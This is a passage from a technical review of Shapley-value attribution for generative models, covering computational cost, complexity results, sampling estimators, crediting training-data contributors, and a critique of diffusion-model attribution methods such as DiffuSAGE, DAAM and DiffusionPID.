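The GPT-2 experiment allowed only about 100 possible continuations, which already makes 9,900 possible changes from one token to another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would make about 2.5 billion. When the output is a whole answer, almost every run produces a unique text, so a table of changes from one text to another would be useless. Nearly every prompt word would also appear to change the output, because different wording counts as a change even when the meaning is the same.

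One way around this is to group answers by meaning. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) groups them to find which ambiguous parts of a question make the answers vary. For "When did the Giants last win the title?", the answers may differ because "the Giants" could be a baseball or a football team. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases, another proposes clarifications, a third answers the question, and a fourth groups the answers. The players are the ambiguous phrases, and the score is the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more groups. A phrase gets credit for how much clarifying it reduces the entropy.

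Entropy describes a whole distribution of answers, so it gives each coalition a single value, but the program still has to estimate that value from samples. The paper warns against using separate model calls for each coalition. The answers to the unclarified question should be distributed like a weighted mixture of the answers to its clarified versions. If they are, clarifying a phrase cannot raise the entropy on average. Separate calls can break this relation and make a helpful clarification appear to raise the entropy.

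Distributional values could use the same groups as categories, for example to estimate how often a prompt word changes a refusal into an answer. The exact formula for the Gumbel method no longer applies, because a group's probability depends on many sampled tokens, but the program can still count changes across runs with shared seeds. Because a second model groups the answers, the counts also depend on how it groups them.

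## The cost of evaluating coalitions

To compute Shapley values from new outputs, a program has to run the generator again for every coalition. For an image generator, the cost in network passes is

$$\text{coalitions} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{denoising steps} \times \text{passes per step}$$

A ten-word prompt has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions. With 20 seeds to average out the randomness, 50 denoising steps and two guidance passes per step, the total is

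$$1{,}024 \times 20 \times 50 \times 2 = 2{,}048{,}000$$

Evaluating the coalitions requires generating 20,480 images, which takes about 28 hours at five seconds per image. Integrated Gradients took a little over four hours for the same number of seeds.

Adding a single player doubles the computation, as does doubling the seeds or the steps. Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens. If all of them were players, there would be about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions, and generating one image for each would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

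A developer may also want to know when a word matters. Switching each word on or off separately at each of the 50 steps can show this, but it turns ten words into 500 players with about $3 \times 10^{150}$ coalitions. Dividing the run into five blocks of ten steps leaves 50 players, which still have far too many coalitions to evaluate them all. Grouping words also reduces the number of coalitions. "A small dog wearing a red hat" has 128 coalitions of words, but only eight if the players are "a small dog", "wearing" and "a red hat".

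For text, Naudot and colleagues count calls to the model. With ten features, their standard variant makes 10,240 calls because it queries each coalition ten times. The cached variant makes 1,024, a sliding window of three features makes 64, and leave-one-out makes 11. In their timings for 4 to 10 features, running time grew exponentially for the standard and cached variants and roughly linearly for the other two, which don't satisfy the efficiency axiom.

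### What the complexity theorems say

Every coalition has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so a single unknown score could change the result. A program that can only query the model therefore has to score every coalition to get an exact answer. A faster exact method has to use the model's internal structure. In a linear model, for example, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value can be computed without scoring them all.

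Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out when such shortcuts exist for independent features in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. They proved that computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, up to polynomial extra work. It is at least as hard because the SHAP values add up to the actual output minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the actual output gives the average.

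The other direction needs a trick, which also works for deleted words. Suppose a program keeps each of $n$ words with probability $q$, independently of the others. If $V_k$ is the sum of the scores of all coalitions with $k$ words, the average score is

$$A(q) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, V_k$$

Computing $A(q)$ for $n+1$ values of $q$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine every $V_k$. To find the share of "hat", the program runs this calculation on the other words twice, once with "hat" always present and once with it always absent. The two resulting sets of $V_k$ are enough to compute the share because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size.

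For a ten-word prompt, this takes 20 averages per word, each over 512 prompts, so it saves no computation unless the model's structure makes the averages quick to compute. They are quick for linear regression, because its average output equals its output for the average input. But Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact SHAP values for logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid activations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

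Averaging over coalitions in a different way may not make the computation easier. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) finds the same link to average outputs for other indices from game theory, although some of these indices can be easier to compute than the average output.

Baseline Shapley values, which don't average over data, are easier to compute than conditional ones for some models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that decision trees and linear regression have polynomial-time algorithms for baseline and interventional Shapley values even when the features are correlated, a setting in which the conditional version is intractable. For neural networks, however, they prove that even the baseline version is hard to compute.

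The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values also depends on the network's shape. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, the computation is tractable when the width of the layers is fixed but remains hard when only the number of layers is fixed. The paper also gives a fast exact algorithm for tensor trains, models built as a chain of small arrays, and shows that it runs well in parallel.

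These results make it unlikely that any exact algorithm is fast for every network and every number of players. They don't show that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for any particular trained generator, because a hardness proof needs only some difficult networks in the family. But the layers of large generators are thousands of units wide, and no one has found a structure in them that would make exact values fast to compute.

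The theorems describe how the amount of computation grows as players are added, so a developer can still compute exact Shapley values for ten words. The theorems also apply only to exact values, and a developer who accepts a small error can avoid the exponential growth.

### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the players could join, so a program can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each order, the program starts with the empty prompt, adds one token at a time and records how much the score changes. With 77 tokens, each order involves 78 prompts, so 100 orders need at most 7,800 generations per seed. At five seconds per generation, that takes about 11 hours.

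| Players | All coalitions | Generations for 100 orders, per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 1,024 | at most 1,100, or about 480 with a cache |
| 77 tokens | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | at most 7,800 |
| 10 words at each of 50 steps | $3 \times 10^{150}$ | at most 50,100 |

If the seed stays the same within an order, the score changes along that order add up exactly to the full prompt's score minus the empty prompt's score. The average over orders therefore also satisfies efficiency.

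Repeating all 100 orders for 20 seeds would take nine days. Giving each order its own seed is usually better, because the 7,800 generations then cover 100 seeds instead of one and still give an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values in the expected game.

The error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Suppose the full prompt raises the score by 1, and the change from adding a given token has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders. After 100 orders, the standard error of that token's attribution is 0.02, which is larger than the average token's attribution of 1/77, or 0.013. The estimate can identify a few dominant words, but the ranking of the rest is mostly noise. Reducing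 the standard error to 0.002 would take 10,000 orders and 780,000 generations.

Sampling has little benefit with ten players. A hundred random player orders produce about 480 different coalitions on average. Using all 1,024 requires only about twice as many evaluations and leaves no sampling error.

### One pass or one pass per token

Re-scoring an answer with an autoregressive model takes one pass per coalition, because the answer's tokens are already known and the model can process them in parallel. Regenerating the answer takes one pass per new token for each coalition, in sequence. Ten players form 1,024 coalitions, so for a 500-token answer, re-scoring takes 1,024 passes and regeneration takes about 512,000.

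The difference in time is smaller than this suggests, because both methods process a similar number of tokens and a pass for one token takes much less arithmetic than a pass for 500. Regeneration is slow mainly because the hardware has to read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. Generating answers for many coalitions in parallel lets them share each read.

Coalitions are hard to evaluate for reasoning models because, as Naudot and colleagues warn, the models' internal "thinking" makes every call computationally demanding. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, regenerating all 1,024 coalitions produces more than 20 million tokens per seed. At 50 tokens per second, running them one after another would take almost five days. Re-scoring is still fast, but it leaves out any effect a word had by changing the reasoning. A practical compromise is to use fewer players.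 Treating five source documents as the players gives only 32 coalitions and 640,000 tokens per seed.

Outputs from diffusion models can't be re-scored with so little compute, because calculating their likelihoods takes many passes. Re-scoring an image may take as much compute as generating it.

### Faster explanations of long documents

TextGenSHAP, by Enouen and colleagues, reduces both the number of coalitions and the computation each one requires. It first treats whole documents as players, then splits only the documents whose attributions exceed a threshold into sentences, and only the highest-scoring sentences into words. Suppose there are 10 documents, each with 20 sentences of 20 words. If TextGenSHAP splits two documents and then four of their sentences, it examines 10 documents, 40 sentences and 80 words instead of 4,000 words.

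This assumes that a document with a low score contains nothing important. The assumption can fail if one sentence in a document supports the answer and another undermines it, because their effects may cancel.

A second way to save time is to recognise repeated answers. When a few words are removed from a long document, the model often gives an answer it has already given for another coalition. TextGenSHAP stores all earlier answers in a tree and checks them in one decoder pass. If the model's preferred tokens match a stored answer to its end, the model doesn't need to generate anything further. Otherwise, TextGenSHAP generates the new answer and adds it to the tree. The check doesn't change the result, but it saves time only when answers repeat, as short factual answers do and 20,000 tokens of reasoning almost never will.

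The last trick applies to Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each passage separately, so the program can encode all passages once and then hide some of them from the decoder. Most current chatbots process the whole prompt as a single sequence, so removing a passage changes the vectors of every token after it.

Enouen and colleagues timed the method on T5 models with ten documents and 100 orders, using one A100 GPU. Ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question. The hierarchy and the answer tree together reduced this to about an hour or less. With ten orders, the time for the largest model fell from about two hours to five minutes. For the Fusion-in-Decoder model, the time for document-level explanations fell from several minutes to less than ten seconds.

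TextGenSHAP's attributions also differ from ordinary Shapley values because the method sets any decrease in an answer's probability to zero when a token joins a coalition. If a token raises the probability by 0.4 in half of the coalitions and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its Shapley value is 0, but TextGenSHAP gives it 0.2. The attributions therefore no longer add up to the change in the answer's probability.

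### Getting more from each coalition

In the simplest sampling scheme, a pair of coalitions that differ only by "hat" provides information only about "hat". Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses each coalition's score to estimate every player's value. It fits one number per player so that the sum for the players present predicts the coalition's score as closely as possible. If the fit includes all coalitions with suitable weights, these numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP fits them to a sample of coalitions.

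Kernel SHAP works best when the scores are nearly additive. In the toy model that writes "noir" or "blanc", they are exactly additive. The probability of "noir" is 0.12 with an empty prompt, and "black" adds 0.61 and "dog" adds 0.15, whether or not the other word is present. Scores for image prompts are rarely this close to additive, since "red" may matter only if "hat" is present.

Witter and colleagues add a correction for what the fitted model misses. They fit a simple function $f$ to the sampled scores, compute its Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only for the remainder:

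$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

Shapley values are linear, so the values for the original scores equal the values for any fitted function $f$ plus the values for the remainder, which is the difference between the scores and $f$. If $f$ is linear or a set of decision trees, fast algorithms can compute its values exactly. Only the remainder's values then need sampling, so a better fit means less noise. If the remainder varies a tenth as much as the original scores, the sampling error also falls about tenfold, which would otherwise take 100 times as many samples. The estimate stays unbiased only if $f$ is fitted on different coalitions from those used to estimate the remainder's values.

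Across eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with sampled orders, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. If these ratios are for squared error, as in the paper's plots, sampling would need about 11 times as many orders to match the largest reduction. The experiments used 10 to 640 coalitions per player, which for 77 tokens means 770 to 49,280 generations. With few samples, the tree-based version does worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees have too little data.

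Sparse-interaction methods are meant for such small budgets. They assume most combinations of players don't matter. For example, if 77 tokens interact only in pairs, 3,004 numbers determine the scores of all $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions: one constant, 77 individual effects and 2,926 pair effects. If most of those effects are zero, far fewer than 3,004 samples may be enough to find the rest.

Witter and colleagues describe one such method, ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the scores, extracts the strongest interactions and computes Shapley values from these alone. It is more accurate than Kernel SHAP with up to about five coalitions per player, or 385 generations for 77 tokens. Beyond that, Kernel SHAP is more accurate, because ProxySPEX discards the weaker interactions and more samples can't remove the resulting error.

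A program can also use the fitted trees as a surrogate and report their Shapley values as the final attributions. This is simple and has no sampling noise once the trees are fitted. But the attributions then add up to the difference between two of the surrogate's predictions, which may not match the difference between the generator's scores. Checking completeness on the surrogate will not detect this mismatch.

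### Using a faster generator

Few-step generators reduce the number of network passes needed to evaluate each coalition. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce in a few steps what the original does in many, and can also merge the two guidance passes into one. With four steps and one pass per step, the ten-word example needs 81,920 passes instead of 2,048,000, a 25-fold reduction.

If a product already uses the distilled generator, this saving involves no approximation. If the distilled model stands in for a slower one, the explanation relies on both models responding to missing words in the same way. They may produce matching images for complete prompts but differ on fragments such as "small wearing a", because distillation may have included few of them. A developer can test for this by running a few dozen coalitions on both generators and comparing the scores.

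Another option is to run the original DDIM sampler with fewer steps. This preserves many high-level features of the image, so a ten-step run may be enough to find the words worth a full analysis.

### When the players supplied the training data

Shapley values can be used to divide credit for a generator's quality among the contributors of its training data, perhaps in order to pay them. The players are artists, photographers or hospitals. Evaluating a coalition requires training a new model on only its members' data, then generating enough images to score the model.

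Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* that training a diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU days, and that generating 50,000 images to measure quality takes about five more. To avoid training from scratch for each coalition, they remove the full model's smallest weights, keeping between a quarter and just over half of the total, and briefly fine-tune this pruned model on each coalition's data. They then use Kernel SHAP to estimate the attributions.

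The method was tested on small photographs from 20 classes (CIFAR-20), portraits of 50 celebrities, and paintings by 258 Post-Impressionist artists. Evaluating each coalition took 10 to 23 minutes, which was 5.3 times faster than retraining for the photographs, 10.4 times faster for the portraits, and 18.6 times faster for the paintings.

To check the attributions, they retrained models on 100 new coalitions, each containing half of the contributors. They predicted each model's score by adding up its contributors' attributions, then compared the predicted and actual rankings. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were 0.61 for the photographs, 0.26 for the portraits and 0.61 for the paintings. The best competing methods reached 0.31, 0.22 and 0.25.

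The weakness is that the pruned model has already learned from every artist, so 200 steps of fine-tuning on a coalition without a certain artist may not erase what it learned from that artist's paintings. Lin and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded as the number of steps grows, but the proof assumes a convex training objective, which neural networks don't have.

*SurrogateSHAP* dispenses with training altogether. To imitate a model trained on 50 of the 258 artists, it takes the full model and generates images only from prompts that name those 50. It scores the resulting collection, repeats this for several hundred coalitions, fits decision trees to the scores and uses the trees as the surrogate. The paper compares the method with real training and with the pruning method:

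| | CIFAR-20 | Paintings | Fashion products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 20 classes | 258 artists | 100 brands |
| Coalitions sampled | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| Minutes per coalition, real training | 234 | 129 | 105 |
| Minutes per coalition, pruning | 27 | 14 | 54 |
| Minutes per coalition, SurrogateSHAP | 11 | 11 | 35 |
| Rank correlation, pruning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, SurrogateSHAP | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

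Here "real training" means training from scratch only for CIFAR-20. For the other two datasets, it means fine-tuning an existing model on the coalition's data. The scores are the Inception Score (which rewards clear and varied images), the average aesthetic rating, and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. (The paper's text gives 0.44 for the paintings, but its table has 0.39.)

For CIFAR-20, evaluating the 600 coalitions would take about 98 days with retraining, 11 with pruning and 4.5 with SurrogateSHAP. Retraining on all 1,048,576 coalitions would take about 470 years.

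The pruning method does much worse here than in the original paper, but the tests aren't directly comparable. For example, Lin and colleagues gave every painting the same prompt, while SurrogateSHAP needs prompts that name the artist.

SurrogateSHAP's speed depends on the strong assumption that the model's pictures "by Van Gogh" would hardly change if the other artists had never been in the training data. The method therefore ignores what one artist's work contributes to pictures in other styles, which may matter a great deal. If the model learned to draw hands from one artist's paintings and now draws them that way in every style, that artist gets no credit for the pictures in other artists' styles.

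The paper tests the assumption by comparing the imitated scores with those of models actually trained on the same coalitions. For CIFAR-20, the typical error was 7 per cent of the range of scores, slightly more than the 5 per cent difference between two training runs with different seeds. For the fashion products, the error was 27 per cent, against 12 per cent between training runs, so the assumption holds less well there.

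The evidence that the trees need fewer coalitions is also mixed. In artificial games with ten players and 512 sampled coalitions, SurrogateSHAP had an error of 0.010 and Kernel SHAP 0.085. But ten players form only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating twice as many would have given the exact answer. The result for the 258 artists is more informative. With fewer than three coalitions per artist, the trees predicted the rankings better than Kernel SHAP did from the same scores.

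The paper also applies the method to a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. In the generated images, one classifier's prediction of the patient's sex correlated with another's prediction of melanoma (0.21), although the two should be uncorrelated. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of this correlation to one hospital, whose images often contained dark hairs. Retraining the model without that hospital's data reduced the correlation to almost zero, which confirms the finding. However, with ten hospitals, leaving out each one in turn would have taken only ten training runs.

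Paying contributors requires more from the attributions than identifying who caused a problem, because payments depend on the size of each attribution. The rank correlations show that the attributions predict which coalitions produce better models, but they don't show whether the sizes are right, since doubling every attribution would leave the ranking unchanged.

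## Attribution methods for text-to-image diffusion models

*SurrogateSHAP* computes Shapley values for the people who supplied an image generator's training data. No published study appears to have computed Shapley values for the words of a prompt. Researchers have instead built methods that use only part of Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value.

These methods can disagree widely about how much a single word contributes to an image. Suppose a model correctly draws "a dog wearing a red Santa hat". Santa hats are usually red anyway, so deleting "red" and regenerating with the same seed hardly changes the picture. One method may attribute much of the hat's colour to "red", and another may attribute none of it.

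### DiffuSAGE

*Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (Yadeta, 2025), a master's thesis from Addis Ababa University, is the most direct attempt to apply Integrated Gradients and Shapley values to prompt words. Its DiffuSAGE method explains images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, to score how similar the image is to the prompt. The baseline replaces each word with a zero vector or a null token.

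Yadeta describes DiffuSAGE as a combination of Integrated Gradients and Aumann–Shapley values, but the thesis's formulas for the two are identical when the baseline is zero. The printed algorithm uses neither method and instead takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to each word's vector at each denoising step, without following a path or multiplying by the distance from a baseline. It then sums the gradients over the steps, giving more weight to steps with large gradients or to steps where stopping early would lower the similarity most. Using gradients without a path brings back the saturation problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to solve.

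The experimental settings list a 25-point path and 100 denoising steps. With two guidance passes per step, this would take 5,000 forward passes plus the backward passes. The printed algorithm needs only one denoising run, or 200 forward passes, and it is unclear which version produced the results. Yadeta had to exclude some high-resolution images because the GPU ran out of memory.

Finally, the program rescales the attributions to sum to 1, which is possible for almost any list of numbers. The efficiency axiom requires the attributions to sum to the change in similarity, so the rescaling doesn't satisfy it, although Yadeta says it does.

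In the thesis's formula, the prompt affects the similarity score in two ways, through the picture and through the caption that CLIP compares with it. "Red" could therefore receive credit for making the caption fit a red hat, even if the word doesn't change the hat in the picture. Comparing every picture with the original prompt would avoid this problem.

DiffuSAGE also produces a heat map for each word. It multiplies the word's attention map, which shows how strongly each part of the image draws on the word, by the size of the score's gradient at each location. In the printed algorithm, that gradient is the same for every word, so two words' heat maps differ only because their attention maps differ.

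On a test that adds words back in order of attribution, DiffuSAGE scored 0.82 and the best competitor scored 0.73 (higher is better). On a test that removes words in that order, DiffuSAGE scored 0.55 and the best competitor scored 0.60 (lower is better). The results table doesn't include the number of prompts or a margin of error. Two of the three competitors come from *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024). They were designed to show which regions of an unfinished image the network concentrates on at each step, so their scores for ranking words aren't directly comparable with DiffuSAGE's.

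Yadeta also surveyed 51 people. For "a man drinking coffee", DiffuSAGE ranked "coffee" first, but only 11 respondents did, and 21 chose "man". Yadeta treats agreement as support for the method and disagreement as a sign that it finds something people miss, so no answer could have counted against it. For each of three heat maps, 76 to 94 per cent of respondents picked the right word, but plain attention maps might have done as well. DiffuSAGE is a reasonable prototype for a master's thesis, but these results are weak evidence that its attributions are correct.

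### Changing the prompt

Perturbation methods change the prompt and look at the new image, so they don't need gradients. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies this approach to models that edit an image according to an instruction. It runs the model on slightly changed versions of the instruction, with the same input image each time. This is close to scoring a sample of coalitions, but the results are Shapley values only if the method also applies the Shapley weights.

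*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for text. It doesn't extend to images because it relies on exact matches between tokens, and an image contains no tokens that match the prompt's words. A method that regenerates the image for each coalition doesn't need these matches.

*Follow the Flow* (2025) comes closest to evaluating coalitions. Its method encodes the full prompt, keeps the vectors of any chosen subset of tokens, replaces the rest with padding vectors and generates an image. In one example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" represents a pelican. Scoring the images for every subset would be enough to compute Shapley values. But the players would be encoded vectors, and the vector for "Santa" may still contain information about "red".

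Information from the prompt can also end up in vectors outside the word positions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that masking the vectors at all the word positions left images visually similar to the originals, while keeping only those vectors made the images collapse. Most of the prompt's influence therefore came through the end-of-text and padding vectors. By contrast, *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that images made from the word vectors alone matched the prompt as well as images made from all the vectors, and that padding mainly added visual detail. For "two dogs writing poetry", the padding vectors alone produced some features of the scene but no poetry writing.

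The two studies' results may differ because they tested different models or replaced the removed vectors with different things. If the first result holds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, DiffuSAGE has a further problem, since it assigns credit only to the words' vectors.

### Information from denoising errors

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measure a prompt's influence without gradients. If a caption fits a picture, a network that reads the caption should be better at removing noise from the picture than one that doesn't. The program takes the finished image $x$ and blends it with known noise $\epsilon$, as in training, to get $x_\alpha$. The noise level $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so high values mean little noise. The network then predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it. For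 an ideal denoiser, meaning one with the smallest possible average squared error at every noise level, the following identity is exact:

$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big[ \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\|^2 \Big]\, d\alpha$$

The left side is the amount by which the prompt raises the log-probability of the image. The right side is the total reduction in denoising error. A squared error is a sum over pixels, so each pixel $j$ gets its own share:

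$$i_j = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big[ \big(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\big)_j^2 - \big(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\big)_j^2 \Big]\, d\alpha$$

These shares add up to the log-probability gain. This is a kind of completeness, but it divides the prompt's effect among the pixels of the output, not among the inputs. (In Stable Diffusion, the "pixels" are positions in the compressed image. The program adds up the channels at each position and enlarges the resulting map.)

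The method re-scores an existing image, so it doesn't need to run the sampler or backpropagate through it. Each noise level is a separate comparison that needs only forward passes. With 50 randomly chosen noise levels, comparing the prompt with the null prompt takes 100 forward passes, as many as generating one image in 50 steps with guidance. Integrated Gradients took the equivalent of 15,000 forward passes. Like all re-scoring, however, this method doesn't show what the model would have generated without the prompt.

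Kong and colleagues often use a second version, which squares the difference between the two predictions:

$$i^{o}_j = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big[ \big(\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\big)_j^2 \Big]\, d\alpha$$

This version is less noisy and never negative, but it equals the first only on average. Suppose the redness of a pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 without the prompt and on 2 with it. For a pixel with redness $x$, the first version gives $2x - 2$, while the second gives 2 whatever the redness. A pixel with redness 2 therefore gets 2 from both, but one with redness 0.5 gets −1 from the first, because the prompt made that value less likely, and 2 from the second. The non-negative map shows where the prompt changes the model's predictions, even where the image doesn't match them.

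Real networks are not ideal denoisers. The two errors have opposite signs in the formula, so the estimated total can be too high or too low. The pixels' shares add up to the estimated total even when it is wrong, so checking completeness can't reveal the mistake. Some evidence suggests the total is still informative. On a test of whether a model understands how the objects in a picture are related, using the total to choose captions gave the right one 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.4 per cent for OpenCLIP, which has the same text encoder as the Stable Diffusion model in the test.

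To measure one word's contribution, the program compares the full prompt with the prompt minus that word. For the Santa hat, suppose (with invented figures) that adding "red" to the rest of the prompt raises the image's log-probability by 2, adding "Santa" raises it by 5, and adding both raises it by 5.1. Removing "red" from the full prompt then lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, while removing "Santa" lowers it by 3.1. Kong and colleagues report a real case in which "airplane" by itself carried information about the plane in a photo, but added almost nothing once the caption also said "turboprop".

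The values 0.1 and 3.1 don't add up to 5.1 because they are leave-one-out scores. But the identity gives a score for every coalition, so one could use it to compute Shapley values, which would be 1.05 for "red" and 4.05 for "Santa" and would add up to 5.1. Kong and colleagues don't compute them. Doing so for all seven words of the prompt would take 50 forward passes for each of 128 coalitions, or 6,400 passes, half as many as regenerating 128 images. Some of the coalitions would again be fragments, such as "wearing a Santa".

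### Splitting the information between two words

A word that adds little given the rest of the prompt may be irrelevant, or another word may already say the same thing. Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, try to tell these cases apart. They split the information that two words $w_1$ and $w_2$ carry about an image, or about one of its pixels, into four parts:

$$i(w_1, w_2; x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

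The redundancy $r$ is what both words convey, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each conveys alone, and the synergy $s$ is what they convey only when they occur together. "Baseball" and "bat" have high synergy because together they indicate the wooden bat rather than the animal.

The first word's own information is $r + u_1$, and the second's is $r + u_2$. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the method needs another rule. Let $h_k$ be the surprise of word $k$, the negative logarithm of its probability. After someone sees the image, the remaining surprise is $h_k - i(w_k; x)$. Dewan and colleagues then define

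$$r = \min_k h_k - \min_k \big[ h_k - i(w_k; x) \big]$$

They take the word probabilities from BERT, a language model that never sees the image. The table applies the rule to the hat, with two invented values for the surprise of "Santa":

| Surprise of "red" and "Santa" | Redundancy | Unique to "red" | Unique to "Santa" | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 6 and 7 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 2.1 |

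In the first row, "red" adds no information about the hat beyond what "Santa" already provides. In the second row, BERT assigns "Santa" a higher probability, and the redundancy doubles although the image generator hasn't changed. The generator determines only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is −1.9 in both rows.

The Shapley value of a word is its unique part plus half the redundancy and half the synergy. For "red", this gives 1.05 in both rows, so the Shapley value doesn't depend on BERT. However, it can't show whether a word's credit comes from overlap with another word or from their combination, which DiffusionPID is designed to show.

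Dewan and colleagues also treat the non-negative version of the information as equal to the log-probability gain for a single image. The redness example shows that the two can differ, and the formula for the remaining surprise needs the log-probability gain.

"DiffusionPID" uses redundancy to look for bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female", while "teacher" had 0.10 with "male" and 0.42 with "female". The pattern is plausible, but the formula also uses BERT's probabilities for "male" and "female", so part of the difference may come from BERT. The experiments cover only two phrases at a time, although a version of the method takes the rest of the prompt into account.

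### Cross-attention maps

Attention maps are older and simpler. Each cross-attention layer assigns every prompt token a weight at each location in the unfinished image. The weights at a location sum to 1, and the layer uses them to average vectors computed from the tokens. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022) enlarge these weights to the size of the image and add them up over layers and denoising steps to produce one heat map per word. They rejected gradients because a map would need a backward pass through all the steps for every pixel, and perturbation because it produced very different images in pilot experiments.

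DAAM uses neither a score nor a baseline. Its attention weights at each location sum to 1 across the words, whatever effect the words have, so a large weight doesn't imply a large effect. Suppose a location on the hat has a weight of 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "Santa", and both words contribute a redness value of 1, so the weighted average is 1. Removing "red" would shift all the weight to "Santa" and leave the average at 1, even though DAAM's map for "red" highlights the hat.

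Tang, Pandey and colleagues tested whether the maps outline the objects that the words name. On images generated from ordinary captions, the best setting reached an average precision of 53.7 for common objects, against 14.1 for random maps and 74 to 79 for models trained to outline objects. The maps can therefore locate a dog, but this result doesn't show that the word "dog" caused it to appear. They also conclude that punctuation and conjunctions influence images most, because the maps for these cover 37 to 44 per cent of the picture, but they did not test this by deleting commas from the prompts.

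*Seg4Diff* (2025) studies attention in diffusion transformers, a newer type of image generator. Even with an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attended to distinct, meaningful regions of the picture, so a neat map doesn't prove that a token's meaning shaped the region. Disturbing attention in layer 9 produced irrelevant images, while disturbing it in other layers made the images only slightly worse. Adding up the maps from all layers, as DAAM does, could therefore hide the layer that matters most.

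### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a network's output. In its basic form, each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to their contributions, so the total stays the same. This resembles completeness, although the method has no explicit baseline.

Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, store the network's activations during generation and pass relevance back from the last denoising step to the first. Their algorithm starts from the network's final activations, so it doesn't explain a particular feature of the image, such as a hat. It also rescales the relevance of the unfinished image after every step, so the scores for the prompt's words no longer add up to the original total.

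The paper shows results for one prompt, "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill". At the second step, the scores for all the words were close to zero. By the thirtieth, "cat" and "sitting" dominated and "window" scored very low. Deleting "on a window sill" would have shown whether that low score was right, but the paper evaluates the tool with a survey of 35 users. The users rated their own understanding of Stable Diffusion at 1.97 out of 5 before using the tool and 3.83 afterwards. These ratings provide little evidence about whether the scores are accurate.

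*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes a generator whose layers combine into a single matrix for any given input, so each token's exact contribution to a denoising step can be calculated from that matrix. This works only for generators built from such layers, which rules out Stable Diffusion. The contributions at each step also don't show how a word affects the finished picture. According to the paper, the link between relevance and changes in the image is "not immediately clear" because the denoising process is very unstable, although replacing the highly relevant "flamingo" with "pizza" did change the picture completely.

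### Predicting the effect of removing a word

For the Santa hat, the methods would report the following:

| Method | What it keeps | What it gives up | Result for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSAGE, as printed | Gradients | Path, baseline and completeness | A share of 1, possibly large |
| Information given the other words | An exact score, if the denoiser is ideal | A total over words | 0.1 |
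| Shapley values from denoising errors | All four axioms | Realistic prompts for some coalitions | 1.05 |
| DiffusionPID | A total for two words | Independence from a language model | 2 shared with "Santa", 0 of its own |
| DAAM | Nothing | Score, baseline and completeness | A bright map over the hat |
| Relevance propagation | Passing relevance backwards | A fixed total | A positive or negative score |

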